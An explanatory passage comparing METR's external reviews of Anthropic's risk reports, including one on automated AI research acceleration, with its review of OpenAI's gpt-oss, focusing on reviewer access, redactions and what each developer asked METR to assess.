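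In its review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, and by publication it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's written answers. Anthropic had already deployed Opus 4, so METR could influence the report but not the model's original release. The gpt-oss reviewers gave their advice before gpt-oss was released, when it could have made more difference.

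Anthropic published METR's review alongside its own report. Anthropic largely agreed with METR but did not endorse every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements. In a later review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original text and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. OpenAI did not allow METR to make this kind of comparison between the draft and final versions of the gpt-oss paper.

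METR has also published disagreement, as in its November 2026 assessment of what Anthropic had written about the risk of AI speeding up AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The public report understated how close the company was to a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

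METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats whether a threshold was crossed separately from the overall level of risk. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's main conclusion and still challenge how it applied a threshold. METR could not have published that kind of finding about the biology thresholds for gpt-oss, because OpenAI had not shown METR those thresholds.

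The gpt-oss reviewers had documents, transcripts and an hour with the researchers. METR had far more access at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

More access did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. After the gpt-oss review, METR could disclose that it had removed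 a passage and what the passage concerned, but it gave no similar list of the evidence it had to leave out.

METR gave a verdict on Anthropic's risk but not on OpenAI's. The main difference between the reviews is what each company asked METR to assess. Anthropic gave it a written argument that the risk was low, with claims that METR could accept or reject one by one. OpenAI gave it a method to improve, and left the argument that gpt-oss was below High to the SAG. A developer's power over publication doesn't explain the different outcomes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.
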